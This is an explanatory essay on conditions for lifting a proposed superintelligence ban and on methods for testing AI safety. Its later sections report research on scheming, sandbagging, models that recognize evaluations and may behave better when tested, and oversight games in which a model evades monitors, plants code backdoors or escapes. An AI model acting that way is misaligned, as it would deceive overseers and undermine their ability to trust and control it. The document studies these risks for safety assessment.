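Another of the Declaration's principles, "No Reckless Architectures", could matter more than the conditions. It rules out systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve themselves autonomously, and it sets no condition for lifting that ban. Many researchers expect self-improving AI to be the most likely route to superintelligence, and the Declaration would still rule out that route even after scientists and the public had agreed to go ahead.

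### From confidence to consensus and consent

The table compares the Declaration with FLI's two earlier texts. The pause letter contains several possible standards for resuming, and the table gives the two most demanding.

| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is halted | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Development of superintelligence; separately, systems that self-replicate, self-improve autonomously or resist shutdown |
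| Default duration | At least six months | No limit; continues unless somebody lifts it | Until both conditions hold |
| Standard of safety | Confidence that effects will be positive and risks manageable; protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | It *will* be done safely and controllably | It *can* be done safely and controllably |
| Whose judgment counts | An unspecified "we"; outside experts for the protocols | Scientists, broadly, and the public | Scientists, broadly, and the public |
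| The public's role | None stated in ending the pause | Strong buy-in is necessary | Strong buy-in is necessary; major transitions also need democratic support |
| Certifier | None for the end of the pause; auditors check compliance with protocols | None | None for the two conditions; an independent body reviews highly autonomous systems |

The main advantage of requiring scientific consensus, rather than confidence as in the 2023 letter, is that a laboratory can't establish consensus by itself. A chief executive could have declared himself confident in 2023, but he can't credibly claim that scientists broadly agree with him when they plainly don't.

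Public consent adds a different kind of protection. The pause letter raised concerns about automating fulfilling jobs, but no test in the letter clearly gave the people doing those jobs a way to refuse. Under the 2025 statement, they could refuse a perfectly safe system because they didn't want what it would do to their lives. It also helps that the 2025 prohibition has no time limit, so it can't run out as FLI's six months did.

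The 2025 statement's conditions have considerable drawbacks. The pause letter would have let developers proceed in steps, with more evidence at each one, while the 2025 prohibition is either in force or lifted. The statement also gives scientists and the public a veto each, and either could use it for poor reasons. Scientists tend to agree slowly, and a public that distrusts technology companies might reject a system that would save many lives.

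The prohibition might therefore last a very long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which describes how governments could implement the statement, expects a delay of "potentially decades". DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that neither condition "can be cleanly met", so the prohibition is effectively permanent unless somebody persuades people to relax it.

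The 2025 statement's default favors a permanent prohibition, but people can apply a test that isn't precise. Juries decide every day whether a doubt is reasonable, without a number or an agreed definition, because the law makes it their job. Its conditions are no vaguer than that, but the statement doesn't assign anyone to decide whether they have been met.

### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticized the statement on X when it came out. Mowshowitz quotes or summarizes the exchange that followed. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat, so he was not objecting because he thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

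Ball argued that the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left out how the prohibition would be implemented. Stopping every developer in the world would require a global organization with what Mowshowitz summarized as "essentially unchecked power", and Ball thought such an organization would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

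Mowshowitz replied that these were not the only two choices, and that people could oppose a rush to superintelligence without endorsing a world authority. Another respondent, Simeon, pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralizing power in this way. Mowshowitz's reply is weaker because he didn't describe the alternative, but later work has tried to. A state doesn't need a world government to force it to stop if stopping serves its own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state's choice between racing and joining a moratorium, and finds that joining is in its interest once the cost of losing control is high enough compared with the other stakes.

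Tegmark made a similar argument about China in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a debate released on 21 November by Liron Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. In Shapira's transcript, Tegmark predicts that China's leaders would never let a company build something likely to overthrow them. He argues that the United States could restrain its own companies for the same reason, while the two countries kept competing to build useful, controllable tools.

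This would need much less central power than Ball feared, but it depends on governments believing in the danger. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments still imposed no safety standards. A government that shared Ball's estimate would have far less reason to hold back. Even a government that shared Tegmark's would want to check that its rivals were holding back, so some international inspection seems unavoidable, though inspectors don't need unchecked power to count chips or visit data centers.

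Ball's objection to the wording "until proven safe" is harder to answer. That wording is his paraphrase; the statement requires consensus, not proof. He wrote that he didn't understand how existing research "could really proceed, in practice" under the prohibition. In the debate he said that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that they have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and test it in a constrained setting. If the law allows only a "specially sanctioned group" to do this, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

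The 2025 statement wouldn't stop research on weaker systems, and researchers can learn a lot about control from those. But a model treaty that puts a version of the ban in legal language goes further. The treaty, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), forbids superintelligence and any activities that "materially advance toward" it, because nobody knows which further step would produce it. Depending on how officials read "materially", this could cover some of the experiments scientists would need to reach the consensus the statement requires, so Ball's worry about research was reasonable.

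Tegmark didn't answer it directly in the debate, but he repeated his comparison with research on dangerous viruses, which biologists may do in special facilities with approval. Several laboratories can hold such approvals, so licensed research need not become a monopoly. But the comparison is limited, because biologists can reasonably expect a good laboratory to contain a virus, whereas nobody knows whether any laboratory could contain a superintelligence. Testing whether people can control one would already involve the risk that the prohibition is meant to prevent.

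The evidence would have to come from systems somewhat weaker than superintelligence, with scientists judging at each step whether the results would carry over to the next. The pause letter allowed for this gradual approach, but the 2025 statement leaves it out.

### Would "never" have been better?

Ball told the statement's defenders that he would have "remained silent" if it had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised. He imagined the drafters had added the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz agreed that most people would see it that way, and suspected Ball was wrong about how he would have reacted.

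Ball's preference for a plain "never" makes some sense. He accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, which is also an unconditional moral position and requires no research into when to lift it. If a prohibition has a condition, somebody must do the research that could satisfy it and somebody else must judge the results, and Ball distrusted whoever would get those jobs.

Ball also worries about a powerful global body. If concentrated power is his main fear, he should object more to a permanent prohibition than to a conditional one, because a permanent one would need at least as much enforcement and would keep the enforcers in place for longer.

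FLI's prohibition may differ little in practice from a ban with no exit clause. A forum FAQ, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, defends a separate proposal for such a ban. It argues that every ban has a default exit. If scientists come to agree that the ban is unnecessary and enough of the public supports lifting it, somebody will make the case and eventually win. These are almost exactly the conditions in FLI's statement, so FLI may only have described how a democracy would end any ban. The FAQ concedes that a ban can outlast that agreement, and gives nuclear power as an example. The same could happen under FLI's wording, because meeting its conditions doesn't oblige anyone to lift the prohibition.

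### Demanding a condition before defining it

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, defended vague statements in general. By Mowshowitz's account, he argued that people can first establish that many of them care about something and then work out specific plans. He also asked why the version Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, similarly thought it was common sense and "not an actual detailed policy proposal".

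Tegmark argued that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark instead used the law against child pornography, where he said a broad consensus that some kind of ban was needed created the political will for experts to settle the definitions. He said FLI had deliberately left its statement vague, and that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature".

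Both of Tegmark's examples support leaving "superintelligence" undefined for now. They don't help with the conditions for lifting the prohibition, because neither ban has such conditions. Campaigners against child labor never had to say what evidence would persuade them to allow it again. FLI did offer to end its prohibition under certain conditions. If Kokotajlo was right about the purpose, the offer was meant to reassure skeptics, but it can't reassure them much when nobody can say what would meet those conditions.

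In a later post, *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line*, Mowshowitz wrote that critics faulted FLI for not knowing how to carry out a prohibition safely, but their alternative was to build superintelligence without knowing how to do that safely either. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to go ahead at full speed. It works less well against Ball, who supported narrower safeguards, such as screening synthetic DNA orders so that terrorists can't buy the ingredients for a pathogen.

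When Shapira asked how a law could define superintelligence, Tegmark said it didn't have to, and proposed the Food and Drug Administration as a model, as he had in 2023. If credible experts thought a system could cause serious harm, its developer would have to convince independent experts that the harms were small enough and that the benefits outweighed them. The company would define and measure the risks, and would have to come back later if it failed to make its case. Ball said this was a licensing regime and not a ban on superintelligence, and Tegmark didn't disagree.

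It is a better policy than the statement in several ways, since somebody would make the decision and each developer would get an answer about a particular system. But its conditions are different, because a panel of experts can approve a drug without a broad scientific consensus and without asking whether the public wants it. Tegmark went further and described a starting point that gives the public no role. He said he would be very happy to start with "one very light requirement", a good quantitative case that a system wouldn't overthrow the US government.

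Ball was more worried about requiring public support than about a test of safety. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He said he wouldn't support that law but wouldn't be concerned about how the court voted. He was concerned that a board of unions and other interested groups could reject a useful model because it might displace jobs. He predicted that many signatories had broader worries than Tegmark's. Tegmark agreed and said that Mike Mullen, the retired admiral, had signed mainly over loss of control, while Steve Bannon feared that workers would end up dependent on handouts and religious leaders feared for human dignity.

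A compromise might be possible on a narrow test of whether a system could seize power, since Ball and Tegmark were not far apart on that. They would have had much more trouble agreeing on public buy-in, which would let people refuse superintelligence for the economic reasons Ball wanted to keep out of the decision. But a compromise without public buy-in would not address the objection of signatories like Bannon, which has little to do with whether the machines can be controlled.

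### Has any technology met such conditions?

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether "ANY technology EVER" had met FLI's criteria, listing fire, the printing press, the chemical industry, cars, television and cellphones. The reader said new technologies always set off a moral panic and concluded that the statement was an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever.

The history is partly right. Nobody asked scientists to agree that cars would be safe before anyone built one, and scientists who foresaw the number of road deaths could not have agreed. But a technology can cause a moral panic and still have public buy-in. Millions of people complained about television and cellphones and bought them anyway. Those two technologies might well have passed a test of public support, though only after people had seen what they did. FLI wants the public to decide before superintelligence exists.

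Medicines and aircraft are closer to what FLI has in mind, because companies have to show that each new product is safe enough before they sell it. But regulators judge one product at a time. They never had to find that medicine as a whole would be done safely, which is roughly what the 2025 statement requires for superintelligence. Probably no major technology has met this requirement in advance, mostly because none has had to.

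Whether that makes the test unreasonable depends on how much harm a failure would do. Tegmark agreed that people had dealt with fire and cars sensibly, by letting accidents happen and then adding fire codes and seatbelts. He argued that this approach stops working when a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many, and he thought superintelligence was such a technology. He said governments already recognize this danger in hydrogen bombs, which no private person may own.

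Ball preferred the older method, in which companies release a technology, courts make them pay for harm, and standards develop from experience. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that liability "does not help you" in that case, and that extreme risks are a classic reason for governments to act in advance. But he didn't find the evidence of extinction risk persuasive enough to justify a prohibition. If he did, he would have little reason to exempt superintelligence just because cars never faced such a test.

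## How could confidence that risks are manageable be tested?

FLI's pause letter said that powerful AI should be built only when there is confidence that its risks are manageable. Testing that confidence requires specifying what a developer must show and what evidence would show it. Engineers in other dangerous industries write an argument that a system is safe and let outsiders challenge the argument, or they set a maximum probability for each kind of harm. Some AI researchers hope to prove mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits. All of these methods are harder to apply when the system is more capable than the people assessing it.

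### A safety case with outside reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, started a research program on them in 2024, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues apply the idea to deployment and to development, which they take to include training. A developer could therefore write a safety case before a training run, but would have to base it on evidence from smaller models and on its plans for monitoring the new one.

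In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. It reasoned that a model could cause such harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled people and knew enough about its own circumstances (situational awareness). DeepMind argued from test results that Gemini did not meet both conditions.

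Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case that its models were incapable of scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers had to choose their own definition before they could start: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

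The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had not required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a coding error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. The Knight loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage was well above it. Both were accidents, so they don't directly refute DeepMind's claim about scheming, but they suggest that a scheming system might need only one poorly checked change to cause severe harm.

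Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini was not very stealthy on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would not be stealthy in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers worked mostly from published material, so DeepMind may have had better evidence than they saw. They thought the gaps were typical of the field.

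METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had much better access for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

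METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer asking to start a training run has no such record for the new model.

A safety case also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses an argument that covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the argument does not extend to Claude Mythos Preview. Barrett and colleagues point out in discussing DeepMind's safety case that DeepMind is actively working to give its models many of the abilities whose absence makes them safe.

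This is a serious limit for superintelligence, which would presumably outperform people at deception too. A developer could no longer argue that the system was too weak to cause severe harm. The developer would have to argue that the system was not disposed to cause such harm, or that its safeguards would prevent it anyway. Reviewers would have to look for flaws that the system, being much better at strategy, might find first.

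### A maximum probability of harm

A safety case still needs a standard for "safe enough", and a numerical standard is the clearest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

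To meet a risk threshold, a developer would have to identify the ways its model could cause the harm, estimate the probability of each, and show that the total was below the limit. Koessler and colleagues think this approach is right in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions, and using risk thresholds to help set them. They also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

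Two years later, developers still mostly used capabilities as a stand-in for risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Many also relied on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, but they chose different baselines. If the baseline is the models already on the market, each company can truthfully report that it is adding very little risk, even as the total risk keeps rising.

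FLI wrote in the pause letter that confidence should grow with the size of a system's potential effects, and a risk threshold can express this exactly. Suppose a regulator tolerates an expected loss of up to one life per training run. The expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by the number of deaths, so the highest acceptable probability is one divided by the number of deaths. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so the regulator has to be 99.9% sure it won't happen. For one that would kill all 8 billion people alive, the limit is 1 in 8 billion, and the regulator has to be about 99.99999999% sure.

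It is hard to see how any argument about AI could support the second figure. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a developer's safety argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction if it does. The risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 80,000 times the limit, however low the developer's own estimate is.

The allowance of one life is arbitrary. A regulator who expected a run to save 10,000 lives through better medicine might accept an expected loss of 10,000 lives, which would raise the limit on the probability of extinction to 1 in 800,000. That is still far below even some skeptics' estimates of the risk. If an AI takeover killed everyone, Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01% would mean an expected loss of 800,000 lives, or 800 per run if the risk were spread over a thousand runs. Other people would want a stricter limit than the calculation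 gives, because extinction also prevents future generations from being born.

### Three million clean trials

Developers can test a model many times instead of relying on an argument, but establishing a very low failure rate takes a very large number of tests. If a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below one in a million at that confidence level takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

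*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, so its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because, if each mile is a trial, a million miles without a failure gives only about 63% confidence in that figure. Reaching 95% would take 3 million miles without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if there were one failure. If the developer then fixed the fault, the car would be running different software, and strictly speaking the count should start again.

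The next table applies the rule to the allowance of one life.

| Deaths if the harm happens | Highest acceptable probability | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 24 billion |

Even these numbers are too low if a trial is a single task, because the allowance was for a whole training run and everything the resulting model does. A model might perform a billion tasks. To keep the total probability of a disaster to 1 in 1,000, it would have to fail on fewer than about one task in a trillion, and a tester would need 3 trillion clean trials. Testers also can't wait for actual catastrophes, so they have to count smaller failures, such as a model switching off its monitoring in a simulation, and guess how often those would lead to a catastrophe.

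The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million prompts generated from a hundred templates may be closer to a hundred independent trials. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. Miles already driven would then be weaker evidence about future ones. Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for inputs on which a model fails. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

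### Models that recognize tests

A clean record is also less convincing if the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness." A model with this ability might behave well only while somebody is checking. It might also behave worse in a test because it detects that its actions have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The scores may partly reflect the transcripts' style, since every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The researchers corrected for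 part of that effect.

Li and colleagues deliberately measured only whether models can recognize tests. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently as a result, but there is some evidence that models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal awareness of being tested and found that safety-related behavior changed, though the size and direction differed between models. Later work found that models which mention being in a test often behave more safely, which would make them look safer in tests than they are in real use.

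Testers used to get some warning from what models wrote while reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, as Li and colleagues recount. Anthropic saw such remarks rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the absence of such remarks isn't good evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. When UK AISI compared two later models, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterward, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, so a tester who read only the models' reasoning would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

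The ability to tell tests from deployment extends beyond a few commercial products. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an internal distinction between test and deployment prompts in all six models studied, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a replication on 37 open models.

If a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 30,000 of the 3 million trials give information about real use. By the rule of three, the tester can then claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in a million. If the model recognizes every test, the trials give no information about real use. At a recognition rate of 45.5%, more than half the trials still count, but the tests a model recognizes are probably not a random selection. To find out whether a model would seize power, testers have to offer it what looks like a chance to do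 so, and such chances are rare enough in ordinary work to look suspicious.

Developers can make tests more realistic, or suppress the internal signals that seem to carry a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Both are worth doing, and METR recommended that Anthropic investigate the problem more deeply. But a system more capable than its testers would probably notice clues they had missed, and the testers could not be sure they had removed them all.

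### A mathematical guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argue that tests alone will never be enough for the most dangerous systems, and propose "guaranteed safe AI" instead. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

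The guarantee needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how anything the AI does would affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't. For an AI that designs drugs, the world model would predict what each molecule does in the body, the specification might set a maximum level of toxicity, and the verifier would check every design against that limit before anyone made the drug.

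Proof has an advantage over the other approaches when the AI is more capable than its assessors, because people can check a proof they could never have found, without trusting whoever found it. They also don't need to know how the AI works or what its goals are, provided that the proof covers everything the AI can do.

The difficulty then lies in the other two components. Engineers can write good specifications for avoiding collisions in robotics, but nobody has a formal definition of "harm" that would cover all the advice a chatbot might give. A very capable system looking for a way around a specification might find a kind of harm its writers hadn't thought of.

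The world model can also be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million and the proof covers a million steps, that lower limit is only about 37%. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

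They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer. They also argue that an AI can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough, in which case an accurate world model must be possible. That is less reassuring, because a superintelligence might have an accurate model that people couldn't read, and the verifier needs one that people can trust. They suggest that AI could help write models for human experts to audit. For human behavior, they would let the model allow a range of possible actions and require the proof to cover all of them. But the wider that range is, the harder it would be for a useful system to pass.

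No such guarantee supported the major developers' safety arguments that outsiders reviewed in 2025 and 2026. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini relied mainly on behavioral tests, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 relied mainly on tests, monitoring and judgment. A guarantee would also need a risk threshold, which a proof can't supply. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

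### Weaker overseers and the Compton constant

If people can't assess a superintelligence themselves, they could use other AI systems to supervise it. In scalable oversight, weaker systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and two colleagues, including Tegmark, tried to measure how well this works.

The researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They rated the players' skill with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how often the Guard's side would win if the Houdini's general ability were 400 points higher than the first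 Guard's.

| Game | What happens | Guard's estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right, without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault that the Houdini has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

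Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, although it looks much better than the results for the other games.

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. Engels and colleagues found that more steps help when Guards improve faster than Houdinis as general ability rises. Guards improved faster in every game except Backdoor Code.

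The exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a game about escaping is very different from a real escape. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old by now. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure seems to depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the results. The study is better evidence that oversight can be measured than that it will fail nine times in ten.

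Engels and colleagues call the probability of losing control of a superintelligence the Compton constant. The name comes from a story, which they call apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton estimated the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere before he supported going ahead. They give his estimate as less than 3 in 100,000. A Guardian article, preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about 90 times smaller. Even at one in three million, with roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected loss would have been more than 700 lives.

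Tegmark wants the companies building superintelligence to calculate this probability too. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said. PC Gamer reports that he wants several companies to use an agreed method so that the results create political pressure. With an agreed method, a company couldn't choose one that gave a low number, and two companies that got 1% and 40% would have to explain the difference. Opinion alone can't supply the number because experts disagree so widely. Engels and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton as treating loss of control as the default outcome, Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting its probability at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as thinking it negligible.

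A single probability may not be enough either, because a company would have to keep control every time it relied on such a chain. If each use carries a 10% chance of permanently losing control and the company uses the chain once a month, the chance that it is still in control falls to half in about six and a half months. At 1%, this takes nearly six years. Engels and colleagues call this period the control half-life. A regulator could lengthen it by requiring safer oversight or by limiting how often companies rely on such chains.

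### What "manageable" adds to "small"

A probability threshold limits how likely a failure can be, but people usually call a risk manageable when they expect to cope with the failure. A kitchen fire is fairly likely over a lifetime but usually manageable, because someone smells smoke, puts the fire out and repaints the wall. An AI failure would be manageable in the same way if the developer could detect it quickly, limit the damage, stop it and undo most of the harm.

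Car safety standards rate a hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how controllable it is. Barrett and colleagues applied those ratings to Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind's own safety case dealt with severe harm. Exposure depended on whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Controllability was uncertain because the model might get around oversight. A developer could reduce exposure by giving the model to fewer people and connecting it to fewer important systems.

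Part of this confidence can be tested directly. For each kind of serious failure, a developer could state how soon it would notice, how it would stop the model, and how much damage the model could do first. Outsiders could then plant faults without warning. If they planted 300 independent faults and the staff caught every one in time, then by the rule of three we could be 95% confident that the staff miss fewer than about 1 in 100 such faults. A company could run this test before asking to train a larger model.

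Good detection can make up for a fairly high failure rate. If a model fails once in 100 uses and the monitors miss one failure in 100, only one use in 10,000 produces an uncaught failure. This calculation holds only if the failures and the misses are independent. They would not be if a model were trying to deceive its developer, because it would misbehave when the monitors were least likely to notice. People who plant faults to test the monitors can also use only tricks they have thought of, so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the monitors could catch a system able to invent better ones.

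Drills can't make everything reversible. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Knight Capital's faulty orders lasted only 45 minutes, but the firm still lost money on them. Nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. That risk can be "manageable" only if it is very unlikely, and the developer would have to defend a probability far smaller than tests can establish.

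## How could broad scientific consensus be measured?

Tests can't show that a catastrophe is as unlikely as a careful regulator would want, so any finding that superintelligence is safe would depend partly on experts' judgment. The Statement on Superintelligence makes that judgment a condition for lifting its proposed ban, but FLI didn't explain how to measure "broad scientific consensus".

"Broad scientific consensus" can mean that published papers agree with each other, that scientists give the same answer in a survey, or that a panel approves a common text. Climate scientists have measured consensus in all three ways, and critics have attacked the results each time.

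### Counting papers

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes reported on the abstracts of 928 climate papers from the previous decade. According to the encyclopedia article *Scientific consensus*, none explicitly disagreed with the view that people were warming the planet.

In 2013, John Cook and colleagues surveyed a larger set of nearly 12,000 abstracts. Of those that took a position on the cause of global warming, 97% attributed it to people. But about two thirds took no position, so only a third of the total endorsed the consensus. Critics have emphasized the lower figure, while defenders answer that scientists rarely restate what their colleagues already accept. The defenders are probably right about climate, since fewer than 1% of the abstracts argued the opposite. Skeptical Science, a website that Cook founded, adds that nine studies with slightly different methods reached very similar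 results. Still, someone has to decide how to interpret papers that take no position before a count can be used to measure consensus.

Counting AI papers would reveal little about scientific consensus on whether superintelligence would be safe, because most papers report a new method or a test result and don't address the question. The frontier companies also publish less than they used to at the main academic venues, so the count would miss much of the most relevant work. A count could help assess a narrower claim, such as that a particular control method has survived attempts to break it.

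### Asking scientists

A survey avoids the problem of silence, but somebody has to choose the scientists. In 2008 Margaret Zimmerman, a graduate student of the geologist Peter Doran, surveyed 10,257 earth scientists, and 3,146 replied. The famous 97% agreement came from only 79 of them, specialists who published mainly on climate. A climate skeptic's page, *Do 97% of experts agree with the IPCC*, objects that this excluded 97.5% of the replies and that the two questions were so mild that most skeptics would have answered yes.

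Doran had good reason to single out the specialists, because they knew the evidence best. Of everyone who replied, 82% agreed that human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. The specialists would therefore meet a 95% threshold that earth scientists as a whole would not. The skeptic's complaint about mild questions is fairer, because people who agree that humans contribute to warming may disagree about how dangerous it is.

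Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, has proposed a permanent Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus to run surveys worldwide. He told Times Higher Education that scientists came to accept in the 20th century that smoking causes cancer, but that nobody knows exactly when. In his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, he argues that a claim is safe from being overturned when at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, provided they form a large, diverse and international community.

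The wording of the question caused problems in an early trial. In June 2022, Vickers asked scientists at Durham whether colors exist only in people's minds. According to Coda Story, he expected almost everyone to agree, but they argued fiercely about what a color is.

*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, describes the full pilot, which ran in the summer of 2023. Coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists, almost always at the coordinator's own institution. The scientists were asked to rate one claim, that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%, which is high for such work. The leading climate survey they cite had a response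 rate of 25%.

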